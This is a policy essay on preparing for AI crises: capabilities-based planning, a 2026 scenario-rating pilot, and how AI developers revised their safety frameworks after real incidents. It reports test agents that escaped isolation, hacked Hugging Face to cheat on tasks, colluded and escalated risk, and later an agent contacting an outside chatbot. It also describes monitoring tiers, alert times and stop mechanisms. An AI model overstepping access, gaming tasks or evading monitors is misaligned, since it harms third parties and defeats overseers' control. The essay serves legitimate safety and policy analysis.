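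These steps remained useful despite uncertainty about the attacker, but all four runs used the same attack. The exercise therefore gives no evidence on whether the steps would help after a different one, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. RAND plans to compare results across scenarios.

### Which functions are general

The five proposals mix functions that work in almost any emergency with others that need a particular threat.

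| Function | When it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Backups for finance, food and health care | Almost any long outage, whether or not AI caused it | An attacker may reach backups that share a network with the main system |
| Secure communications | Any crisis in which ordinary networks are unreliable | People need the equipment and training beforehand |
| Emergency powers over AI companies | Misuse, accidents and loss of control | Stolen or published models may run beyond the law's reach |
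| Hotlines and inspectors | Any danger that the staff can recognize | An unfamiliar danger may look harmless |
| Devices that stop a model when its output meets set conditions | Dangers that the designers specified | Other dangers pass through |
| Counterattack on a rogue AI | Loss of control only | RAND's players were unsure how to do it |

The British emergency powers and the Chatham House plan are the broadest of the five proposals. Gomez and colleagues cover many kinds of harm but list only a few threats as immediate triggers. Wasil and colleagues start from three named scenarios but recommend mostly shared functions, much as American civil planners did with their fifteen scenarios. RAND's exercise was built around one threat but also produced some general functions.

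Other response plans deal only with loss of control, so planning for response does not guarantee general capacity. One example is a separate RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). Another is the framework by Gruetzemacher (2026), who notes that little work addresses what to do after an AI system has begun operating outside human control.

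### Harm that nobody can undo

A response helps least when the harm is immediate or permanent, and OpenAI's framework focuses on such harms. Wasil and colleagues largely concede this. They propose a response to the runaway research system that begins with halting its development within 48 hours. For stolen or published weights, they mainly recommend prevention, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

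A terrorist who obtains the weights of a dangerous model must still acquire materials, make a weapon and use it, and defenders can intervene at each step. Suppose that avoidance, defense and remedy each remove 30 percent of the expected harm that reaches them. About 34 percent of the harm then remains (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), or 49 percent if the harm is permanent and cannot be remedied. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which may be too optimistic. In the scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, the same model helps attackers evade checks on purchases of biological materials and makes the disease deadlier.

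Defenders can also start earlier by using immediate triggers, as Gomez and colleagues propose, but this approach is somewhat less general. The EU defines a serious incident by its result, whereas a trigger that works before any harm requires someone to think of the warning signs and list them.

There is no good response to an AI that permanently takes control or kills everyone. Many of RAND's players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as far as it had in the game. Backups and secure communications might help people resist for a time, but only prevention or very early containment protects against this outcome.

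### Checking a capacity before anyone needs it

For years, the United States had no workable measures of what its civil preparedness grants had achieved, and an AI program could easily have the same problem. A government could open an AI emergency office, publish a plan and staff a hotline, and still be unable to stop a model. Terminology can also mislead an auditor. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) uses "emergency preparedness" for preventive measures, meaning those that make catastrophes less likely.

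Drills are the usual proposal, and Wasil et al. and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both recommend them. A drill can show whether officials reach the right people and how long they take, but a scripted drill tests only the response to the emergency its writers imagined.

Financial regulation offers a better way to check general capacity. Gomez and colleagues describe how the Bank of England makes firms set an "impact tolerance", the point at which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. A hospital could similarly set a limit of four hours without patient records, then disconnect its main system and time the recovery. The standard specifies a service and a limit but no threat, so an auditor can check general capacity about as easily as they could check the two-war plan.

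This kind of testing works best for restoring services. Containment of an advanced AI is much harder to test, because a safe stand-in may not behave like the system officials would face. An auditor could time the 48-hour steps in a drill, but passing would be weak evidence that those steps could contain a model that was trying to escape.

### Whether response excuses weaker prevention

Companies decide how much to spend on prevention, while hospitals, utilities and taxpayers would pay for much of the response. A company could therefore save money on safeguards by arguing that society is ready for a dangerous model. Bernardi and colleagues give this argument some support when they say that adaptation offers a better chance of enjoying the benefits of openly released models while reducing the harm.

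That is reasonable if the defenses exist. If hospitals can already withstand the attacks that a model makes possible, restricting the model prevents less harm and still hinders legitimate users. But a company might count defenses that governments have only promised. A rule could prevent this by allowing weaker restrictions only after defenders had passed a test against the relevant capability. Bernardi and colleagues' nine recommendations include staged release, which gives defenders time, but not this condition.

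Most people proposing response capacity also want stronger prevention. Wasil and colleagues call for military-grade protection of some models' weights, and prevention is one of the British think tank's four objectives. Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach "explicitly second-best" and deny that a crisis would be desirable. However, their support for prevention doesn't bind companies or legislators, and response and prevention compete for some of the same specialists and money. Making developers liable for the harm their models cause, as the draft SAFE AI Act would, might do more to keep them investing in prevention.

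### Functions that work against only one threat

General capacity can also be unsuited to a particular threat. Firewalls and malware detection help against many attackers, but Somani and colleagues warn that they may not be enough to contain an AI that has escaped control. Players in RAND's exercise wanted rules of engagement for such an AI because no existing rules fitted.

FEMA's format of a base plan with annexes could be a model for combining threat-based and capabilities-based planning. A government would build communications, backups and shutdown procedures once, then add specialist responses for the few threats that need them. It would also need to work out quickly which threat it faced. Players in RAND's exercise spent a week of game time without knowing this, and until they knew, any action beyond the no-regret steps risked a serious mistake.

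This arrangement makes room for specialist functions, but choosing which ones to fund still requires estimating how likely each threat is. This is especially true of a team that can counterattack a rogue AI, which may never have another use. Comparing each function across several scenarios, as Mengesha and colleagues did in an August 2026 pilot, can at least show which purchases depend on such estimates.

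## A capabilities-based plan for AI crises, August 2026

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seriously applied capabilities-based planning to AI, and they ran a pilot to show how a government could do it. The five researchers worked in a summer program run by Arcadia Impact, without direct funding. They collected a library of AI crisis scenarios, rated what a government might do in each, and ranked the options under several decision rules. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, none more than twice, and they consider the resulting ranking tentative. The pilot is therefore better evidence about the method than about which capabilities governments should buy.

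### Robust decision making by hand

The pilot takes its principles from robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers developed for deep uncertainty. Planners start with candidate plans, test each one in many plausible futures and look for the conditions that make it fail. They prefer a plan that does reasonably well in almost all of them to one that does best in the most likely future but badly in others. Planners who don't use this method usually estimate how likely each future is and choose the plan that does best on average.

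RAND researchers used the method to compare carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology. Their computer model had 30 uncertain inputs and generated 1,611 futures that fitted the economic record of the previous fifty years. For each future, they calculated a policy's "regret", meaning how far its result fell short of the best policy's. A combination of taxes and subsidies had low regret in a wide range of futures.

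The pilot has no computer model; people supplied both the scenarios and the judgments about what would work. *Rebooting AI Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already argued for using methods like this on AI. A later post, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, calls for a model that can generate tens of thousands of AI scenarios and reports having seen no such work in the field. Such a model would be hard to build because nobody has figures for how much a government order would slow an escaped AI. Davis could estimate how far an invading army would get because he knew roughly how fast armies move.

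### Sampling scenarios on three axes

The library covers four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-assisted biological harm and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class, the team varied three yes-or-no features, or axes.

| Threat class | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many have access | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or has not improved itself |
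| Power concentration | Intended or unintended | Authorized or unauthorized use | AI acts alone or a human approves |
| Biology | Intended or unintended | Authorized or unauthorized use | Few or many have access |
| Cyber | Intended or unintended | Few or many have access | AI acts alone or a human approves |

Three axes give eight combinations per class. In the biology class, one combination might be a licensed laboratory accidentally releasing a virus it designed with a model nobody else can use. The opposite might be a terrorist making a weapon with a model anyone can download. If several scenarios fitted a combination, the team chose the most severe.

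This makes it harder to fill a library with versions of one story, as American planners nearly did with terrorist attacks. But features that the team did not vary can still bias the library. None of the axes covers how much warning there is or how fast the crisis develops. In Davis's example of an invading army, speed and delay decided whether extra aircraft would help. In an AI crisis they would largely determine whether a government has time to improvise. Because each combination has only one scenario, it is also hard to tell whether a rating reflects the combination or some detail of the story.

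Four classes of eight should make 32 scenarios, but Mengesha and colleagues say the full matrix has 28. They then compare 29 scenarios with the British government's own futures, without explaining the extra one. The published shares fit a total of 28. For example, 9 out of 28 rounds to the published 0.32, but no whole number out of 29 does. One scenario more or less hardly affects the results, but the combinations missing from the 32 might. Some may be impossible, and others may be crises the team couldn't imagine.

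### Gates and scales

The team writes each capability as a function and a target, such as "contain × deployment". Four of the targets come from earlier research on AI governance, and the team added seven that a government might have to act on in a crisis. Raters then judge each capability in each scenario on three yes-or-no gates and two three-point scales:

- **Applicable:** the scenario creates a need for the capability.
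- **Deployable:** a competent government could field it in time without specific preparation.
- **Necessary:** it has no realistic substitute, and the response fails without it.
- **Effectiveness:** from 1 for no noticeable difference to 3 for changing the course of the crisis.
- **Externalities:** from 1 for money and effort only to 3 for severe harm, such as harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the risk.

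The answers depend heavily on when the government acts. Raters therefore divide the scenario into points in time and find the earliest one at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. They judge effectiveness, necessity and externalities at that point. They judge the deployable gate at the last point before acting would become less effective or more harmful, which gives the government as long as possible to improvise.

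### An unreleased model on rented computers

The ratings in this example are illustrative and do not come from the pilot. In the scenario, an unreleased model copies itself to rented machines at two cloud companies in its developer's own country. The developer's staff notice after six hours and tell the government after 24. By hour 48 the copies have rented machines in five other countries, and by day seven they are attacking payment systems to raise money. The scenario belongs in the loss-of-control class. Few people have access to the model, the harm is tangible, and the model does not improve itself. The capability is contain × compute, which here means making cloud companies cut off the machines the copies are using.

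At hour six the government needs the capability but doesn't know it. At hour 24 it knows, would agree to act and could reach every copy, so raters would judge the capability at that point. Its effectiveness is 3 because two companies could stop every copy. The capability is necessary if the copies used false names and the companies would not shut off paying customers without an order. Externalities are 2 because the companies would have to close some innocent customers' accounts for a few days.

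The capability fails the deployable gate because the government has about a day before the copies spread abroad, and in that time it must find the legal power, the right people at both companies and a way to check that the machines have stopped. RAND's rogue AI exercises, which covered a related task, support this rating. Smith and colleagues found that players thought the US government had a poor ability to shut down vehicles, robots and utilities under attack. In Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, members of Parliament backed an amendment that would let the government close data centers if an AI posed a catastrophic risk. Such a law would give the government the legal power in advance, but it would still have to find the right people and a way to check that the machines have stopped.

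Small changes to the scenario change the ratings. If the cloud companies would act on the developer's request alone, the government's order is unnecessary. If the government learns only on day seven, it can reach only the copies within its borders and might have to shut down whole data centers, so effectiveness falls to 2 and externalities rise to 3. Gruetzemacher distinguishes losses of control that are extremely costly to reverse from those that are impossible to reverse, and a week's delay could turn the first kind into the second.

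### Turning ratings into priorities

A decision rule sets the ratings a capability needs for a scenario to count in its favor, and the capability's score is the share of scenarios that count. If the example is a global catastrophe but does not threaten human survival, the five rules treat its three versions as follows.

| Decision rule | Required ratings | Told at hour 24 | Companies cooperate | Told on day seven |
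|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 | Counts | Counts | – |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 | Counts | Counts | – |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 | – | – | – |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Counts | – | Counts |
| Worst-case | As load-bearing, in an existential scenario | – | – | – |

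Mengesha and colleagues also give a looser version of the worst-case rule that includes global catastrophes. Under that version, the hour-24 and day-seven cases would count too.

None of the five rules uses the deployable gate, so a capability that a government could improvise in an afternoon can rank as high as one that takes ten years to build. The rules also leave out price, which Davis's scorecard included. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method ranks capabilities but does not allocate resources.

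### Why coordination came first

Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries led under every rule except decisive-only. Under that rule, containing a deployed model came first. It was decisive in nine of the 28 scenarios (32 percent), while mobilizing institutions was decisive in only one (4 percent). This is plausible, since bringing the right agencies together helps in almost any crisis but rarely stops it.

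Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rules still give matching results after a full rating, a government could act before settling which strategy it prefers. But some of the agreement is built into the rules. Any scenario that counts under do-no-harm or decisive-only also counts under no-regret, and any that counts under worst-case also counts under load-bearing. Every rule except decisive-only also counts partial effects, which favors capabilities that help a little in many scenarios.

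A capability that helps a little in many scenarios may be worth less than the ranking implies. Suppose coordination has a partial effect in 20 of 28 equally severe scenarios, and containment has a decisive effect in nine. If a partial effect removes 20 percent of the harm and a decisive one removes 90 percent, containment prevents about twice as much harm (9 × 90 = 810, against 20 × 20 = 400). Coordination prevents more only if a partial effect removes more than about 40 percent, and a three-point scale is too coarse to show whether it does.

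One of the rating conventions also favors coordination in the ranking. Raters assume that any capability needed later in the response is already in place, so they judge a coordinating body as if it had containment teams and shutdown powers to coordinate. This lets them judge each capability on its own merits, but a government that created only the coordinating body would get much less from that body than its ranking implies.

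The team's own views may also have influenced the ranking. The lead author had already published *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) and designed the pilot's method, though the other four authors did the ratings. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in ten RAND exercises on an AI-designed virus, the 119 participants' top need was better biological surveillance and early warning. The two results don't directly conflict, because the players faced a single kind of crisis and the pilot's ranking rewards breadth across four. But with 52 capabilities still unrated, nobody knows whether coordination would still rank first.

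The practical advice would take few resources to follow, so it hardly depends on the ranking. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to name a lead institution for each class of crisis and to check their working relationships with AI companies, vendors and allied regulators. The companies matter particularly because, as Chatham House points out, they control most of the relevant data on what AI can do and how it fails. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which followed a roundtable of about 80 people in September 2025, proposed a single coordination hub modeled partly on the US National Counterterrorism Center. A single hub has an advantage over a different lead for each class, because under that plan the players in RAND's rogue AI exercise would not have known at first who was in charge.

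### What a government could not improvise

The pilot points most clearly to the need for early preparation. Mengesha and colleagues rated many capabilities as ones that a government would need but could not improvise. They put this gap at 62 percent for loss of control, 57 percent for power concentration, 38 percent for biology and 36 percent for cyber. The need for capabilities was about equally broad in all four classes, but the gap was smaller for biology and cyber because existing institutions could take on more of the work.

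It is unclear what these percentages are shares of. If they are shares of the capabilities a government would need, it could improvise roughly half of them on average, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that most capabilities would be unavailable in time in the "vast majority" of cases. They may instead be shares of all combinations of capability and scenario, including those where the capability isn't needed. In that case, the shortfall among needed capabilities is larger. The order of the four classes would probably be the same either way.

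Loss-of-control scenarios were also the most demanding, with some needing 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once. If all 12 are indispensable and each has an independent 90 percent chance of working, the response has only a 28 percent chance of working (0.9¹²), rising to 54 percent if each has a 95 percent chance. If so, a government that builds half of the list may get almost nothing for its money. However, the ratings may overstate how many capabilities are necessary, because people who imagine a response in detail tend to find every part of it essential. Biology scenarios had few indispensable capabilities. One power-concentration scenario, about winning a race to advanced AI, had none, which suggests either a gap in the list or a problem that emergency response can't solve.

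Containing computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure seemed useful only as insurance against the very worst cases. The team identified these four capabilities by taking those that existential scenarios required and removing any that global catastrophes also required. But containing a deployed model was decisive in nine scenarios, and the team classed only seven as existential, so it must have been decisive in at least two others. Those may have been national crises, or cyber scenarios whose severity the team had not yet rated. A government should therefore be slow to assume that containment is worth buying only if it believes in human extinction.

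### What counts as "no-regret"

In the pilot, a no-regret capability is one that helps in a crisis without causing severe side effects. Other planners use stricter tests. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* looks for investments that benefit society "regardless of whether a new risk materializes". *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a Noahpinion blog post, requires an intervention to have low costs or clear benefits even if the danger it addresses proves unlikely. The pilot can't apply either test, because something goes badly wrong in every scenario in its library.

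CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a report from a European think tank, shows how much this choice matters. Its evaluators started with more than 40 policy options and kept 20 that did well in five scenarios, including one in which AI progress slows. Their six most urgent options include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and using AI to defend critical infrastructure, but also creating a unified European capital market. Some of these would help in an emergency, and most would be useful without one. CFG was also asking a different question, because it wanted Europe to be competitive and influential as well as safe.

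The pilot partly addresses the problem by comparing its library with the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five futures for Britain: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Every crisis in the library could happen in at least two of the five, so British officials can't easily dismiss any as outside their own planning. But Slow Burn rules out most of the crises. If that future arrives, much of the preparation will go unused, and calling it no-regret assumes that it was cheap or useful for something else.

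### The threat list underneath

The pilot still begins with four named threats. The team took them from existing research and preferred crises with a clear beginning or tangible harm, which tends to leave out slow damage such as people gradually losing influence over their institutions. Starting from a list is not a fatal objection, since Davis did so too, but the pilot does not show that its capabilities would work against other threats. The team could test this with fairly little work by ranking the capabilities on three of the threats and checking whether the ranking predicts what is useful against the fourth. If it does, there is some reason to expect the same capabilities to help against a threat that nobody has listed.

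The scenario list also affects the ranking, because every scenario counts equally. Suppose there are four classes of seven scenarios each. Capability X works only in the seven loss-of-control scenarios, so it scores 7 out of 28, or 25 percent. Capability Y works in four biology and four cyber scenarios, so it scores 8 out of 28, or 29 percent, and ranks higher. Now suppose the team splits loss of control into two classes of seven scenarios, one for models that escape and one for models that sabotage their developer from within, and X works in all 14. X now ranks higher, with 14 out of 35, or 40 percent, against 8 out of 35, or 23 percent, for Y, even though the team has learned nothing new about either capability.

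Mengesha and colleagues recognize that the library's composition acts as a hidden set of weights, but they don't want to add explicit weights because that would bring back the predictions they are trying to avoid. Robust decision making avoids this problem by calculating the weights at which the decision changes. With the original four classes, if biology, cyber and power concentration share the remaining weight equally, X overtakes Y once loss of control gets more than about 28 percent. Officials then need to agree only on whether loss of control deserves more or less than that, not on an exact probability.

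More raters would help with some of the other weaknesses, but a complete matrix has 1,820 capability-scenario pairs, and each pair needs up to five judgments from every rater. The team also tried using language models as raters but reported no results, and says that anyone doing this should first check the models against human experts. Rich Girven of RAND reports that his team took a different approach, running 52 crisis exercises over one year, with nine AI scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play. Exercises produce far fewer comparisons per hour than a rating sheet, but players can ask for capabilities that nobody thought to put on the list.

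### When to start building

The method helps a government decide what to have ready, but not when to pay for it. Mengesha and colleagues left timing out deliberately. They recommend revisiting the ratings whenever events pass "signposts" that planners have agreed in advance, but they don't propose any. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Schwab, Gomez and colleagues, describes an earlier project by the same taskforce on triggers for escalating an incident. Those triggers apply only after an incident has happened, when it is too late to start building anything that failed the deployable gate.

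Choosing a signpost requires knowing how long each capability takes to build, which the pilot's yes-or-no gate does not record. A contact list for cloud companies and a law that lets officials shut down their machines might both fail the gate, but a civil servant could finish the list in a week, while the law might take 18 months. If the government waits to start on the law until a model can copy itself in a laboratory test, the plan works only if the first escape comes at least 18 months after that test. Waiting therefore relies on a forecast about AI progress, and a government that would rather not rely on one has to start on the law now.

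## AI frameworks tested and revised, February to December 2026

AI developers wrote their first frameworks with almost no real incidents to learn from, but in 2026 they had several. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models that had become very good at hacking, and models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. The developers had named most of these threats in advance. Much of the trouble came from safeguards that did not cover where the danger arose and from staff who did not act on early warnings.

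### Anthropic's new policy and the Mythos release

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which no longer commits the company to pausing on its own if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. That commitment had been in place since 2023. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

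This weakens the second half of the if-then commitment. A threshold can still provide a warning, but the warning now leads more often to a report than to a halt in work on the model. Outsiders can more easily see whether a company has stopped work on a model than judge whether its report is fair. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, concluded in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating.

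The first big test came in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model that the company found was far better at hacking than earlier models. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, a public report on its tests, that the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy were not the reason for the restriction. The company knew of the threat but had no formal threshold for it, so it improvised.

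Giving defenders the model first was a sensible response to this kind of threat, because they could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. The same approach would do less against a biological weapon, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The defenders' head start was short, since in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

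### The Hugging Face incident

In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and reached the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were working on difficult hacking tasks and searched other people's computers for the answers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol did a smaller part.

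The test itself contributed, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Some agents (copies of a model that carry out long series of actions) tried riskier and riskier approaches instead of giving up. Agents that were supposed to work separately also began to share discoveries and divide the work. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 percent were among the 198 unsolved ones. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

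OpenAI had already listed the threat before the break-in. It had tracked cybersecurity since 2023 and had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in that category. Its governance framework, published on May 28, about six weeks before the break-in, also listed loss of control (OpenAI, 2026).

But OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards throughout development only for a Critical model, so an internal test of a research model fell outside the main triggers. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off some of its usual protections, as it explained when it disclosed its role on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). This was reasonable, since a model that refuses hacking requests will score below its real ability, but it left the models with unusually weak safeguards during the step meant to measure how dangerous they were.

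eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed cases in which models accessed real organizations' systems during tests.

OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have helped. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. OpenAI was also monitoring many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

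OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring after the incident and knew what to look for. Still, the main failure was incomplete coverage. OpenAI could have prevented the incident by applying its existing protections in one more place, without having to imagine a new kind of threat.

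The July incident was off the list in the sense used in the earlier budget example, even though the list explicitly included both cyberattacks and loss of control. The framework concentrated on what happens when people outside the company get access to a model, but in July the harm began before anyone outside had access.

### Who noticed and who responded

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorized channel and reaching the internet. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, fixed part of the problem and let the tests resume. Their leaders did not know about the communication among agents or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

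Hugging Face's security staff and their AI agents were the first to detect the intrusion, which they stopped and began investigating. The company announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An OpenAI alert went off on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

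This is one of the clearest examples in the AI record of a general response capability at work. Hugging Face had the people and tools to notice unusual activity on its servers and shut it out, which it could do without knowing whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign state or another company's escaped test. The evidence is limited, however, because the agents had already spread widely through its systems by the time it did so, and they were after test answers. An attacker who wanted to destroy data could have done much more damage in the same few days.

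OpenAI's own response was partly improvised. It paused research jobs in which advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then checked each type of job before resuming it. It also shut down and encrypted the research model. The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behavior.

OpenAI had an incident response plan, but the May warning never reached the people who needed it. The safety drills that the company had made a lower priority in 2025 might have exposed this weakness. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run.

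### Astra and the Critical threshold

The threshold method did better in the next test. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the July incident. The company had reached this conclusion only the night before.

OpenAI had listed the threat, tested for it, found a warning sign and acted before it was certain. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model because of its hacking ability. A general promise to be careful might not have had the same effect, because it would not have required anyone to make a decision on a particular day.

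In April 2025 OpenAI had committed to halting development of any Critical model until it had specified the necessary safeguards. In August 2026 it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and declared the new safeguards good enough to release it. OpenAI avoided a complete halt because it already had safeguards to cite when it made the rating official.

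The 25 days between the two announcements also left little time to write a standard and decide that the model met it. OpenAI published some evidence. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the framework still has no target refusal rate. If an attacker made ten independent attempts and each had an 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and filters and account monitoring would catch some of them, so the true risk could be much lower, but the published refusal rate can't show by how much.

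OpenAI also based a test on the July incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same benchmark in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI reduced one known kind of misbehavior, but weaker evidence about other kinds, and the company warned that future incidents may not resemble July's.

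The Critical threshold may also not match the danger well. OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given that rating to the research model that planned and carried out a long attack on Hugging Face without human direction. The threshold concerns attacks on well-protected targets, so whether that model met it depends partly on whether Hugging Face's systems count as well protected. A company that applied strong safeguards only to models rated Critical could therefore have had the same incident again.

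### Safeguards that do not depend on the threat

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting the framework because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out three safeguards. Monitoring detects worrying behavior so that staff can respond. Alignment, which means training a model to act as its developers intend, makes harmful actions less likely. Security limits what the model can reach. Because all three would be useful whether an escaped agent was trying to cheat on a test, steal data or copy itself, this approach is closer to capabilities-based planning than anything in the 2025 framework.

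The monitoring starts with simple detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

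In the worst case, an agent could therefore keep running for about an hour. A response within that time would have been fast enough in July, when the intrusion lasted days. It might be too slow against an agent that had already identified what to take, so OpenAI aims in the long term to shut down severe cases automatically.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model during or after training. Constantin describes this as a fifth of the machine, which is too high unless OpenAI monitors everything. If a company monitors 40 percent of its inference, the monitoring uses compute equal to 8 percent of its total inference compute. Computers doing other work don't add to that amount.

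The measures also caused delays. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It paused its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on August 28, and some smaller experiments were still waiting in September. Since the framework had not required most of these measures, they show that OpenAI was willing to make substantial sacrifices for general safeguards, at least after an embarrassing incident.

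These safeguards still rely on lists of behaviors, with automated investigators looking for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a list covers far more situations than a threat model for one kind of cyberattack, but a model that quietly falsified its research results might not set off an alarm. The strictness of the safeguards also depends on capability. In August OpenAI required monitoring for tool-using training and tests of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and stricter security for Astra and for hacking tests. A capability threshold therefore still determines when the general safeguards apply, though it no longer ties them to a single threat.

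*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the company wrongly treats the incident as mostly a matter of ordinary engineering. The criticism has some force, because better isolation does not explain why so many agents joined a plan that some of them recognized as wrong. But OpenAI identified several causes in its training, including rewards for cheating and agents' willingness to adopt goals from one another. Even if its explanation is incomplete, isolation and monitoring would help, since neither requires knowing why a model misbehaves.

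### A second escape and a faster stop

The new safeguards had a real test on September 20, when an agent in training found a way to send questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI's network. Monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 while it closed the gap.

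Detection was far faster than in the spring and summer, when OpenAI took almost two months to understand what its agents were doing. The decision to stop took much longer than detection. If this alert belonged to the most serious class, the response missed the 30-minute limit by a wide margin. The isolation also failed again, two months after the first incident and despite a month of work on it, but the second layer of protection, which is meant for such failures, worked.

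In November OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. It can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It does this through the systems that run the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop button into each experiment. If Control Room itself fails, output from the most advanced research models also stops. OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35-second delay to zero, but in September people took hours to decide, so deciding faster would save far more time. The company now pauses a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

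The 35-second limit is the kind of standard OpenAI's May framework lacked. An auditor could check it with a stopwatch, without knowing what the model was doing. But it doesn't apply to a copy running on somebody else's computers, so it would be little help after a theft or escape of the kind RAND's players faced.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, arranges the safeguards by stage instead of by threat.

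| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in an isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | Everyday work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, automated filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Any task that individuals and organizations bring to it | Alignment, automated filters and later investigation of suspicious users |

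The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Research now has its own requirements, which corrects the main weakness exposed in July. OpenAI says it is strict about research because the models have not finished their safety training, nobody looks at most of what they do, and experiments can be very large. In one experiment, 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

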